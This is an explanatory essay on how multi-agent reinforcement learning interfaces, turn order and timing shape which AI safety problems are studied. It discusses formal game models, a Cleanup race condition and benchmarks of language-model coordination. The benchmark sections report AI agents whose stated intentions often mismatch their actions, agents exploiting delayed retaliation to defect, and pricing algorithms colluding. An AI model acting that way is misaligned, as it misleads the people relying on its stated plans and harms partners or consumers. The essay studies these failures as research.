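# How environment interface standards shape which multi-agent safety problems get studied

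## What an environment interface fixes, and which safety problems are at stake

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment, meaning a simulated world together with its rules and rewards. Researchers use MARL to study how artificial agents coordinate, compete and exploit one another, because they can repeat a simulated encounter many times and change one thing between runs. The agents and the environment are usually separate programs, often written by different people, so they need an agreed way to exchange data. They do this through the environment interface, a fixed set of calls and data formats for sending observations and rewards to the agents and actions back to the environment.

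An interface that allows only one reward cannot record that one agent gained what another lost, which researchers need to know to study conflict between AI systems. Most researchers nonetheless treat the interface as an implementation detail. It is hard to establish whether such design choices have influenced which dangers researchers study. The simplest interface in wide use is the place to start.

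### From one agent to two

Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, presented a library of single-agent tasks that all share the same two calls, `reset` and `step`. In outline:

```
observation = env.reset()
repeat until done:
    action = policy(observation)
    observation, reward, done = env.step(action)
```

The `reset` call puts the environment in a starting state and returns a first observation. The policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, then picks an action. The `step` call carries out that action and returns a new observation, a numerical reward, and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Gym's `step` also returns a record of extra information. Gym deliberately leaves the inside of the agent entirely to the user, which lets people write learning code in different styles.

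Tasks in which agents collaborate or compete appear in the Gym paper only under future work. Gym did include Go, a two-player game, with an existing program, Pachi, as the opponent. But Pachi was effectively part of the environment, which made Go a single-agent problem. The learning agent saw Pachi's moves as changes in the next observation, and the agent-environment loop had no place for Pachi's policy or reward.

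Suppose both players are to learn. The obvious extension is this:

```
obs_A, obs_B = env.reset()
repeat until done:
    action_A = policy_A(obs_A)
    action_B = policy_B(obs_B)
    obs_A, obs_B, reward_A, reward_B, done = env.step(action_A, action_B)
```

Nearly every line of the two-agent loop contains a design decision that the one-agent loop did not require. A and B could receive the same observation or different ones. B could choose without seeing A's action, as here, or after seeing it. The environment could return two rewards, or one that both share. With a single `done` flag, A cannot leave while B continues, and with two fixed names, no agent can join partway through. The loop also has no separate step for communication, so the designer has to treat messages, such as a warning or promise from A to B, as a kind of action or do without them.

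Changing one of these can decide who wins at rock-paper-scissors. Ray's *Multi-agent environments*, the documentation for the RLlib training library, builds the game as ten rounds of simultaneous moves. The winner of each round gets +1 and the loser gets −1, and each player observes the opponent's previous choice. If player 2 instead moves second and observes the choice player 1 has just made, player 2 can win every time, even with the same actions and scoring rule.

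### Model, interface, environment, benchmark

A formal model is a mathematical description of a kind of decision problem, and an interface is the set of calls that programmers write against. An interface can leave out parts of its model and contain things the model lacks. Gym is based on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes one agent acting on incomplete information about a changing state. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) map the interface to this model in *Gymnasium*, their paper on Gym's maintained successor. `reset` draws a starting state and returns an observation of it. `step` combines the transition to a new state, the observation of that state and the reward, but keeps the state itself hidden from the caller. For practical reasons, the library also signals when an episode has reached a terminal state, which the classical POMDP does not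 do.

An environment is one particular world, such as the rock-paper-scissors game above. A benchmark is a collection of environments plus a way of scoring. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of fourteen small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each battle is an environment, such as five marines against six. SMAC measures success by win rate and includes a default reward, which they encourage everyone to use so that comparisons are fair. A benchmark can also have more than one interface. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), built for settings where agents both cooperate and compete, has twenty environments and three interfaces. Programmers can also write a wrapper, which is code that converts an environment from one interface to another or alters what it passes on. RLlib has ready-made wrappers for two other libraries.

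The complaint that "SMAC ignores conflict" could be about the environments, the interface or the benchmark, and each would need a different fix. In the environments, the game's own scripted AI commands the enemy units, so SMAC cannot be used to study how two learning armies would treat each other. In the interface, `step` returns one reward for the whole team. In the benchmark, only the win rate counts as success.

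### Three formal models of a game

The most general of the models in common use is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), in which all agents act at once, each with its own partial view and its own reward. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write it as a tuple:

⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩

Their test problem gives each symbol a concrete meaning. Two nodes share a broadcast channel, and if both send a message in the same time step, the messages collide and neither gets through.

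- I is the set of agents, here the two nodes.
- S is the set of states the world can be in, five in this problem.
- b₀ gives the probability of starting in each state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: send, or do not send.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive: a noisy sign of whether there was a collision.
- P gives, for every state and every combination of actions, the probability of each next state and each combination of observations. Part of what P encodes here is that the first node, once it has sent its message, has a new one waiting with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.1.
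- Rᵢ is the reward function of agent i, which depends on the state and on what all the agents did. Here it is 1 when a message gets through and 0 otherwise.

When both nodes start with a message to send, the best pair of plans over four steps earns an average of 3.89 out of a possible 4.

The nodes in this problem have the same reward function, which makes the POSG a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Suppose we change only the reward function, the last symbol in the tuple, so that each node earns a point for its own messages and nothing for the other's. The nodes now compete for the channel. Neither gains from a collision, but each does better when the other doesn't send. Because their interests partly agree and partly conflict, this is a mixed-motive setting.

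Planning is hard even when agents share a reward. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal joint plan for a Dec-POMDP over a finite number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents. This means no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. The difficulty comes from separate observations, since neither agent knows what the other has seen. Teams with a common goal therefore give a researcher enough to work on to explain studying only those teams, even without a software constraint.

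SMAC is a Dec-POMDP in both its formal definition and its code. Samvelyan and colleagues define the reward function r without an agent index. The sample program on the page for WhiRL's *SMAC*, the code release from the research group behind the benchmark, passes `step` a list of actions, one for each unit, and `step` returns a single reward.

RLlib is the usual example of a library in the POSG style. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) describes it that way, with agents stepping together and actions, observations and rewards passed in dictionaries that have one entry per agent. The label now needs some qualification, because under RLlib's current rules the agents named in the observation dictionary act next. A designer can therefore have all agents move at once, make them take turns, or mix the two.

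The extensive-form game instead represents a game as a tree of successive moves. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) is a library of mostly board and card games built on this representation. It defines a game by its players, its actions, and its histories, which are all the sequences of actions the game allows. An extra player named chance represents dice rolls and shuffles. The definition also specifies which histories end the game, what payoff each player receives when it ends, and whose turn it is after any history. Finally, it groups together histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. In poker, histories that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards fall into the same group.

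A game tree can represent simultaneous moves by having the players move in turn and hiding the first player's choice from the second. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the first player can write "rock" on a slip of paper and lay it face down, the second can do the same, and then both turn over their slips. A simultaneous game can also represent turns by giving the waiting player "pass" as the only legal action. Bernstein and Hansen's group note that a POSG with a fixed number of steps is a type of extensive-form game. PettingZoo's model, the Agent Environment Cycle (AEC), in which agents and environment step one at a time, is also provably equivalent to the POSG. Mathematically, then, the choice of model rules out very little.

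### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. For example, driving on either the left or the right works only if everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, one fine-tuned on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull right) and one on Indian rules (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same model without the specialised training. This shows that two agents can block the road even when each follows a good convention. The failure rate has little bearing on current systems, because GPT-3.5 is obsolete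 and the training almost guaranteed the clash.

They use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Their low-stakes example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant does this, the restaurants show as full and nobody can get a table. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all lose if all defect. In 2024 results on GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the best of fifteen models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

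Collusion is cooperation that harms others. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms that adapt to competitors, margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations. Hammond and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, though collusion has to be inferred from the data on prices and margins.

These problems require different things from an interface. A single shared reward is enough to study miscoordination, as long as the agents choose separately. Conflict requires separate rewards, because agents that share one reward rank every outcome alike. Two sellers who collude to keep prices high are cooperating well by the measure of their own rewards, but their cooperation counts as collusion because buyers lose. If the buyers exist only as a demand curve inside the environment, no reward records that loss, so the researcher has to anticipate it and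 add a separate measurement. The formal model can accommodate this. Hammond and colleagues point to a framework by Foxabbott and colleagues that treats preventing collusion as changing the actions, observations or rewards of a POSG.

### How an interface could steer research

An interface may have no way to represent the problem a researcher wants to study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a unit in SMAC would abandon a damaged teammate to save itself. The researcher can log which units die, but every unit receives the team's reward, so none has an interest of its own that could conflict with the team's. Studying the question would require rewriting the environment to return separate rewards, and the interface would then no longer be SMAC's. Strict impossibility of this sort is probably rare, because the formal models translate freely into one another and programmers can easily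 write wrappers.

More often, the interface can express the question, but doing so takes extra work. Terry and colleagues give several examples from interfaces in the POSG style. To play chess through one, the programmer has to keep supplying dummy actions for the player who is waiting. When an agent dies or a new one appears, lists change length in the middle of an episode, and the learning code has to handle the change. Tracking which agent's action produced which part of a reward requires a two-dimensional table instead of the standard list. A determined researcher can work around these problems, but they might well stop a student with a deadline. However, Terry and colleagues were promoting a rival design, so they had good reason to emphasize the inconvenience.

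Some difficulties would remain even with a better interface. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred cooperative problems partly because games with diverging interests are hard to evaluate, since the score depends on which opponents one tests against.

Defaults are the hardest route to notice. *EPyMARL 2.0*, a release of a widely used MARL training framework, works with environments that give each agent its own reward. But unless the user sets `common_reward` to False, the framework adds all the rewards together and trains every agent on the total. Loading a mixed-motive environment without changing this option therefore turns it into a team problem. The experiment will run and the agents may cooperate, but only because the software has merged their interests. RLlib's function for grouping agents also sums the group's rewards. According to Ray, algorithms such as QMIX, a popular method for training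 teams, require grouping, so choosing one of them also means training on the summed reward. The individual rewards are still kept in a separate record. Both examples are in the layer between the environment and the learner rather than in the environment's own interface, but that layer works as a wrapper and has the same effect on what the agents learn from.

### Different results, or different questions

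The claim that an interface changes results needs different evidence from the claim that it changes which problems researchers study. An interface changes results when researchers ask the same question through two interfaces and get different answers, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Researchers can test for this by running the experiment with both interfaces. More mundane software details can also change results. WhiRL warns SMAC users that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II, but this doesn't show that a game update changed what the field cares about.

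The other claim is that an interface changes which questions researchers ask. No single experiment can test this, because it concerns the studies people would have done with different tools. Evidence has to come from sources such as the topics of papers before and after a standard spread, or researchers' own accounts of why they chose a problem. Hammond and colleagues observe that, until recently, most multi-agent work dealt with either pure cooperation or pure competition. This is at least compatible with the claim, since a single team reward cannot represent mixed motives. But they give other reasons why multi-agent risks have had so little attention: few multi-agent systems were in use, and the safety of even a single agent was far from solved.

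The choice of problem can also shape the interface. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted to study cooperative problems, gave their reasons, and wrote a `step` call that returned one number to suit them. If SMAC's interface influenced anyone's choice of problem, it was that of the people who adopted it later, some of whom may never have considered those reasons.

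## Turn structure: who acts when

The rock-paper-scissors example depended on whether player 2 chose before or after seeing player 1's move. An environment interface usually determines this for the researcher, because it fixes when the environment collects each agent's action and when it sends new observations.

Under simultaneous stepping, every agent gets an observation and submits an action, and the environment then computes one new state from all the actions together. PettingZoo's *Parallel API* documents an interface of this kind, similar to RLlib's. Under sequential stepping, the environment takes one agent's action and updates before the next agent chooses. This is the library's default, and PettingZoo's *AEC API* gives the loop, here in outline:

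```
env.reset()
for each agent named by env.agent_iter():
    obs, reward, done = env.last()
    env.step(policy(obs, agent))
```

`agent_iter` supplies the name of the agent whose turn it is, and `last` returns what that agent can now observe and the reward it has accumulated since its previous turn. An agent has to wait until its next turn for the reward from a move because that reward may depend on what the other agents do in between.

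Asynchronous stepping has no rounds. Agents act at different rates, or whenever they choose, and the environment keeps changing while an agent decides, as it does for drivers and traders. Neither PettingZoo loop works this way. A designer can approximate it by dividing time into many short steps, but this has a drawback discussed later.

### The Agent Environment Cycle

The formal model behind PettingZoo's default, the Agent Environment Cycle (AEC), has the same states, actions and observations as a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Terry and colleagues change how the game gets from one state to the next. They treat the environment as an extra agent, number 0, whose only action is a null action, and they replace the POSG's single transition function with separate pieces:

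- Tᵢ(s, a) is the state that follows when agent i takes action a in state s. It involves no chance.
- P(s, s′) is the probability that the environment's own step moves the game from s to s′. All the randomness in the state transitions is here.
- Rᵢ(s, j, a, s′, r) is the probability that agent i receives reward r when agent j takes action a and the state goes from s to s′, which ties every reward to the move that produced it.
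- ν(s, i, a, j) is the probability that agent j acts next, given that agent i has just taken action a in state s.

The last of these, the next-agent function ν, makes the turn order part of the game. In the card game Uno, a reverse card changes the direction of play and other cards make a player miss a turn. The designer can write such rules directly into ν. For example, if a is "reverse", the probability of acting next moves from the player on one side to the player on the other. The environment always takes the first step, so it can draw the starting player at random.

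Extensive-form games can also express changing turn orders, but in their textbook form they give rewards only at the end of the game. Reinforcement learning usually needs rewards during play, which AEC games allow after every step.

### Why the two models are equivalent

It is not obvious that a model in which agents move one at a time can represent a game in which they move together. Terry and colleagues prove it can by queuing the actions. Take a POSG with two agents, A and B, in state s. The matching AEC game has states of the form (s, a_A, a_B), meaning the original state plus a slot for each agent's action. One simultaneous move then takes three steps:

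1. A acts. Its action goes into the first slot, and s does not change.
2. B acts. Its action goes into the second slot, and again s does not change.
3. The environment acts. It reads both slots, draws the new state s′ with the probability the POSG gives for that pair of actions, and pays out all the rewards.

B learns nothing from moving second, because in this construction each agent's observation depends only on s, not on the slots, just as players in rock-paper-scissors can't read each other's face-down slips of paper. With N agents, N + 1 steps of the AEC game reproduce one step of the POSG. If the two games have the same probabilities over states before a round, they have the same probabilities after it, so by induction these probabilities match throughout the game. Observations and rewards also match.

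The opposite conversion, from an AEC game to a POSG, requires the POSG's state to include whose turn it is. All agents submit an action at every step, but the transition function uses only the action of the agent named in the state, then picks the next agent with ν. If the AEC game has random rewards, the state must also include the rewards just drawn, because a POSG's reward function is deterministic.

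So both models can describe the same games. They are equivalent in that the same behaviour leads to the same probabilities of states, observations and rewards, but they can differ in how long they take to run and how likely a programmer is to get them right. The queue replaces one call with a separate call for each agent. Terry and colleagues added the parallel interface partly because fewer Python calls make environments with very many agents run faster. They expect serious slowdowns in the sequential interface with significantly more than 10,000 agents.

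### Converting between them in practice

According to PettingZoo's documentation, any parallel environment can be converted to AEC. The conversion wrapper's source code closely follows the proof. It stores each agent's action in a dictionary and passes the dictionary to the original environment's `step` only after the last agent in the round has acted.

The documentation lists two conditions for converting an AEC environment to a parallel one. The environment must step through every live agent in a fixed order, and it must not update anyone's observation until the round is over. Unless the environment's author has set a flag called `is_parallelizable`, the code stops with an error message that the conversion is "not generally safe". If the flag is set, the code checks that agents come up in the expected order and that none drops out in the middle of a round, but it doesn't check observations.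 If someone sets the flag on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 2 sees player 1's choice, the converted game will run without an error, but player 2 will have to choose before seeing player 1's move, which turns a game that player 2 always wins into a fair one.

The same reward can also fall at different time steps in the AEC and parallel versions of an environment. In the AEC version, an agent receives everything it earned between one of its turns and the next. In the parallel version, it receives everything it earned between the first agent's move and the last agent's. The difference arises when the environment gives rewards in the middle of a round, and it may lead a learning algorithm to credit a reward to a different action.

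The source code also has a wrapper for turn-based games, which passes on the current player's action, discards the others and records whose turn it is. It follows the proof's second construction almost line for line and preserves the order of moves, but users have to know to choose it.

Other libraries inherit these choices. According to *Multi Agent*, a documentation page for a library that takes its multi-agent environments from PettingZoo, the library currently supports only parallel environments because they "subsume" AEC ones. This is right about the formal models but misleading about the software, where converting from AEC to parallel, unlike the reverse, works only under certain conditions. Someone who wants to use the library to study a game in which agents watch each other move has to convert the game correctly first, and may end up studying a different game if they don't know the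 conditions.

### The Cleanup race condition

A programmer can also get the order of moves wrong inside a single environment. Almost all game code handles agents one after another, even when the interface presents their moves as simultaneous. If two agents try to enter the same square, which one gets it may depend on their order in an internal list, even though that order should not matter. Programmers call this a race condition.

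Terry and colleagues found a race condition in an open-source version of Cleanup, a popular social dilemma played on a grid. Agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but apples appear only if agents clean the river. An agent cleans by firing three parallel beams up to five tiles forward. Each beam passes over clean tiles, then cleans the first dirty tile it reaches and stops. All the agents choose their actions at once, but the code fires their beams in the same order every turn, by agent number.

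Suppose the river has a near dirty tile and a far dirty tile. Agents X and Y can both hit the near one. Only Y can reach the far one, and only once the near one is clean. Both choose to clean.

| Numbering | First beam | Second beam | Tiles cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is agent 1, Y is agent 2 | X cleans the near tile | Y's beam passes over it and cleans the far tile | 2 |
| Y is agent 1, X is agent 2 | Y's beam stops at the near tile and cleans it | X hits nothing dirty | 1 |

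The agents stand in the same places and do the same things in both rows, and only the programmer's choice of which to call agent 1 differs. A researcher who counts cleaned tiles to find out who contributes and who freeloads would record one tile for X in the first row and none in the second.

According to Terry and colleagues, the bug "had gone unnoticed for years". The developers had considered ties, since the same code picks at random when two agents try to move into one space, but they missed this case. The bug's effect on published results is unknown, because Terry and colleagues demonstrate it with this kind of worked example rather than by retraining agents with and without it.

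They use the bug to argue for sequential interfaces, which they say rule out this whole class of bugs, but a sequential interface would fix only part of the problem. If X went first, Y would see that the near tile was clean before choosing, so Y would no longer act on an outdated observation. But if Y went first, the far tile would still stay dirty, so the result would still depend on how the agents were numbered. Putting the existing game in PettingZoo's parallel-to-AEC wrapper wouldn't help either, because the wrapper passes the queued actions to the same `step` function, which fires the beams in the same order. A repair that keeps the moves simultaneous would work out where every beam lands, using the state of the river at the start of the turn, before cleaning any tiles. X and Y would then both hit the near tile, whatever their numbers.

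Making agents take turns to fix race conditions has another drawback. It prevents two agents from reaching for the same thing at the same moment, each unaware of what the other is about to do. Although such a clash may be a bug in a game about cleaning rivers, it may be the subject of a study on miscoordination or conflict.

### Chicken with and without a visible first move

The game of Chicken shows how much turn structure matters. Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

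| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that the drivers choose simultaneously, and that B swerves with probability p. A expects 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p if it swerves and 4p if it goes straight. These are equal when p = ½. The same holds for B by symmetry, so there is an equilibrium in which both drivers swerve half the time. They crash when both go straight, which happens with probability ½ × ½ = 25%, and each earns 2 on average.

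If B sees A's move before choosing, B swerves when A has gone straight, since swerving gives it 1 and crashing gives it 0. If A has swerved, B goes straight, for 4 rather than 3. A can work this out in advance, so it goes straight and B swerves. The predicted crash rate is zero, with a payoff of 4 for A and 1 for B.

The drivers' interests clash just as much as before, but the crashes have disappeared because the turn order now determines who gives way. If the interface always lets agent 1 move first, agent 1 always gets the 4. A safety researcher who tested agents only in this version and counted crashes would find nothing wrong. They would have to compare the two payoffs to see the conflict.

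In a third version, the drivers act in turn but A's move is hidden from B. This is the queue from the equivalence proof. B faces the same choice as in the simultaneous game, so the 25% equilibrium returns. The equilibrium in Chicken therefore depends on whether the first move changes the second mover's observation. An AEC environment can be written either way, so knowing that an experiment used a sequential interface is not enough to determine the equilibrium.

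The 25% comes from the symmetric equilibrium, which is most relevant to agents with no history together and nothing to tell them apart, such as two copies of one model meeting for the first time. The simultaneous game has two more equilibria, in which one driver always swerves and the other never does. Agents that train together for long enough might settle into one of those, so the 25% is not a forecast for every pair of trained agents.

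### Language models at the philosophers' table

In the dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on the same side, they all wait for a second fork and nobody ever eats. Computer scientists have used this puzzle to study deadlock since the 1960s. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gives it to language models and varies the turn structure. The prompt tells each model to avoid deadlock, maximise the total number of meals and keep the distribution fair, so any failure is due to miscoordination rather than conflicting goals.

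At each turn, a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees its own state and whether its two forks are free. After a meal, the environment puts both forks back. In simultaneous mode, all the philosophers choose based on the same snapshot of the table. In sequential mode, they choose one at a time and see the effects of earlier moves. Switching modes in the package described on PyPI's *DPBench* page only requires changing one argument in the function call that runs the benchmark.

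In the main comparison, the same model played all five philosophers in each episode, and they exchanged no messages. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 each ran for 20 episodes per mode, and the others, including a random baseline, ran for 30. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Player | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% [11, 47] | 0% [0, 16] |
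| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% [34, 74] | 60% [39, 78] |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% [48, 86] | 25% [11, 47] |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% [74, 97] | 0% [0, 11] |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% [59, 88] | 0% [0, 11] |
| Random | 13% [5, 30] | 0% [0, 11] |

The effect of the mode is far too large to be chance for Gemini and Llama. The random player deadlocked less often in simultaneous mode than any of the language models did, though its interval overlaps with GPT-5.2's. Copies of one model often all do the same thing, which random players rarely do. In an episode with three philosophers, all three GPT-5.2 agents reasoned that following a consistent order would help, picked up the right fork first, and deadlocked.

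Newer models have replaced all five, so the individual rates matter less than the difference between the modes. That difference is hard to interpret because Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe sequential mode in two ways, first with all the philosophers acting in turn within a timestep, and then with only one acting per timestep. The released code would show which is correct, but the random player's results strongly suggest the second. In simultaneous mode, with five philosophers acting, it produced 0.303 meals per timestep, or about 0.06 per action. In sequential mode it produced 0.048 meals per timestep. If one philosopher acted per timestep, that is also 0.048 per action, close to the simultaneous rate. If all five acted, it is only about 0.01 per action, roughly a sixth of the simultaneous rate.

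If so, an episode of 30 timesteps gave each philosopher thirty actions in simultaneous mode and only six in sequential mode. Philosophers in sequential mode had better information, but they also had much less time to reach a deadlock. Six actions are enough for one, since the three-philosopher table deadlocked at timestep 4, and Gemini's results are so lopsided that the shorter episodes probably don't explain the whole difference. Still, a clean test would give each philosopher the same number of actions in both modes.

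Claude and Grok also failed in sequential mode, for a different reason. About 36% of Claude's actions in its deadlocked episodes were waits, against 11% for Gemini in the same condition. In the episodes that ran out of time, no philosopher held two forks or released one. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count a long stretch without progress as deadlock, so the 60% includes episodes stalled by hesitation as well as circular waits. They attribute the failures to a habit of waiting rather than to weaker reasoning, and suggest that a different prompt would probably reduce it. Each philosopher had only six actions, so one that waited a third of the time would have about four left to pick up two forks. The short episodes may therefore have made the habit look worse than it is.

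The tie-breaking rule creates a milder version of the problem in Cleanup. When two philosophers reach for the same fork in simultaneous mode, the one with the lower number gets it, so philosopher 0 wins every contest and philosopher 4 loses every one. The rule makes runs reproducible, and it has no effect when all the philosophers reach for the fork on the same side, because no two of them are then reaching for the same fork. But it could distort the benchmark's fairness score, which measures how evenly the meals are spread.

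One round of messages did not reduce deadlock. The rate stayed about the same for Gemini, at 87%, but rose to 93% for Llama and from 5 episodes in 20 to 13 in 20 for GPT-5.2. The messages arrived a timestep late, so by the time a philosopher read its neighbour's message "I will grab my left fork", the neighbour had already grabbed it. GPT-5.2's stated intentions also matched its actions only 29% of the time. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari instead gave Gemini three rounds of discussion before each action, deadlock fell from 90% to zero in 20 episodes, and with five rounds only one episode deadlocked. The extra rounds required four to five times as many model calls. Letting the model remember the last three or five timesteps made no detectable difference.

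Other changes reduced deadlocks without altering the turn order. Gemini's deadlock rate also fell to zero when the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left, and it fell to 10% when the number of philosophers rose from five to ten. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the failure to the protocol around the model. Their table suggests that this goes slightly too far, since deadlock rates under the same protocol and prompt ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini, so the choice of model also mattered a good deal.

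In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari also say that most multi-agent benchmarks for language models have the agents take turns, and so never test simultaneous decisions. They had an interest in this gap being large, since they were introducing a benchmark to fill it. But turn-taking is a natural default for systems that work by conversation, and a researcher who tested only turn-taking would have seen Gemini and Llama coordinate without any deadlocks.

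### Delay and the speed of retaliation

In the experiments so far, the results depended on whether one agent could see another's move before acting. When agents meet repeatedly, how soon they can respond also matters. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then move on to new partners, for 32 rounds or more. If both cooperated, each earned at a rate of 10 points. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 14 or 18, depending on the version, while the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, each earned 4 or 8.

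Every condition had the same payoffs and game length, but the conditions differed in how often a player's choice could take effect. In continuous time, players could switch whenever they liked and saw the other's switch almost immediately. The second condition divided the minute into eight equal steps, and the third treated it as a single step. Once players had some experience, the median pair's cooperation rate was 89% in continuous time, 25% with eight steps and zero with one. In follow-up sessions with between two and sixty steps, cooperation rose almost linearly as the steps got shorter and came close to the continuous-time level with one-second steps.

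Standard game theory does not predict this. If the game has a known last step, both players should defect there, so there is nothing to protect in the step before, and the argument unravels back to the start whether there are eight steps or eight hundred. Friedman and Oprea explain their results by assuming that players will put up with small losses. Let x be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, y the payoff when both defect, and τ the time it takes to react, as a fraction of the game. Suppose a player simply keeps cooperating until the other defects. Compared with the best possible timing, this player misses the chance to defect first, worth (x − 10)τ, and earns nothing instead of y until it reacts, which costs another yτ. The total loss is

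(x + y − 10)τ

and it doesn't depend on when the other player defects. In the hardest version, with x = 18 and y = 8, this comes to 16τ. In continuous time players took about 0.6 seconds to respond, so τ is about 0.01 and the loss is 0.16 points out of a possible 10, hardly worth worrying about. With eight steps τ is 0.125 and the loss is 2 points. Median cooperation in that version was 81% in continuous time and zero with eight steps.

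The length of a step is therefore part of the dilemma an environment designer creates, even though it isn't in the payoff table. Step length also matters for collusion. Friedman and Oprea open with a computerised system from the early 1990s that let airlines change prices quickly and watch each other do it. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep fares high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. The airlines were cooperating with each other in the same sense as the students were.

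*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) describes a related experiment with language models. Two copies of GPT-5-mini, or two of Claude Sonnet 4, played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing once a second. Each choice took effect and became visible to the opponent only after a fixed delay of between 0 and 20 seconds. The prompt told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay. It also gave both agents the same personality, which was highly agreeable, highly neurotic and not at all conscientious.

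Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell substantially with delays of 5 or 10 seconds, and partly recovered with delays of 15 or 20 seconds, giving a U-shaped curve for both models. Mutual defection hardly changed, while exploitation, where one agent defects and the other cooperates, rose and then fell. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that its opponent "didn't retaliate against my defection", took this for patience, and defected, though the retaliation may not have arrived yet.

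The downward half of the curve agrees with Friedman and Oprea, since in both experiments slower retaliation makes defection more attractive. The recovery does not match their results, because people whose minute had only two steps barely cooperated. Nishimoto and colleagues say the recovery happened because the agents mostly copied their opponent's last visible move and, being agreeable, soon went back to cooperating. With a moderate delay, one defection sets off a chain of retaliation and counter-retaliation, but with a long delay, each retaliation takes so long that fewer chains form. A simple simulated agent that copies its opponent 80% or 90% of the time, and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay, produced much the same curve.

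That simulation shows the explanation could be right, but it doesn't rule out others. It ran only ten trials for each delay. All of them used one unusual personality, and the explanation for the recovery depends on it, so less agreeable agents might show no recovery. The length of the game may also matter. Nishimoto and colleagues measured cooperation over the last 20 seconds of a 60-second trial, and with a 20-second delay an agent can see and respond to very little before the end. A longer trial with the same delays would show whether cooperation recovers or whether the 60-second trial ends too soon for agents to retaliate.

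### Questions that fixed steps hide

In all the loops shown so far, the environment does nothing until someone calls `step`. An agent can take a millisecond or ten minutes to choose an action, and the environment will be in the same state when it finishes. This is convenient for training and makes experiments repeatable on different computers. But because the environment doesn't change while an agent thinks, a researcher using the standard loop can't study whether an agent that reasons for longer loses out to one that reacts quickly, or whether agents under time pressure stop checking what the others are doing.

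A loop in which every agent acts once per round also removes differences in speed. Nishimoto and colleagues motivate their study with robots at a road junction, where one pair of agents has a delay of 1 millisecond and another pair 50, but in the experiment both agents always had the same delay. It therefore did not test whether a faster agent would exploit a slower one, which is the more worrying question for safety. A fixed step also sets how long each action binds the agent that took it. In Chicken, the driver who moves first wins because going straight is final. If that driver could still swerve a moment later, the other might hold out, and the crash rate would depend on how late either driver could change course.

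Designers can bring time back into the environment by making the steps very short, letting agents repeat their last action by default, and counting each decision by a slow agent as several steps. Friedman and Oprea reckon that more than 300 steps a minute come close to continuous time for people. Calling a small neural network 300 times takes little compute, but each call to a language model may mean another round of reasoning. Nishimoto and colleagues used one choice per second, which already required 60 decisions from each agent per minute of play.

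Coarse steps can bias results in either direction. Friedman and Oprea's students cooperated less when the steps were longer. But Friedman and Oprea also cite a 1993 study by Huberman and Glance of prisoner's dilemmas played between neighbours on a grid. Cooperation survived when all the players updated at the same moment and vanished when they updated at different times, so the synchronised clock had been producing it.

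## Observation access: who can see what

In the third version of Chicken, the drivers took turns but B could not see A's move, and the crashes returned. The environment's observation function determines what B can see by turning the full state into a separate observation for each agent.

SMAC, the StarCraft II benchmark, has fairly typical rules for what agents can observe. Each unit observes a circle around itself with a radius of nine. It receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every other unit inside the circle, and the last action of each ally there. It receives nothing about units outside the circle, so a distant teammate looks the same as a dead one. Samvelyan and colleagues provide a second output, the global state, which covers every unit on the map. The learning algorithm may use it during training, but the agents may not use it when they play.

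PettingZoo keeps the two apart with separate calls:

```
obs = env.observe(agent)      # what this agent can act on
everything = env.state()      # a global view, for training or logging
```

Farama's *Basic Usage*, a page of the library's documentation, warns that not all environments support `state`.

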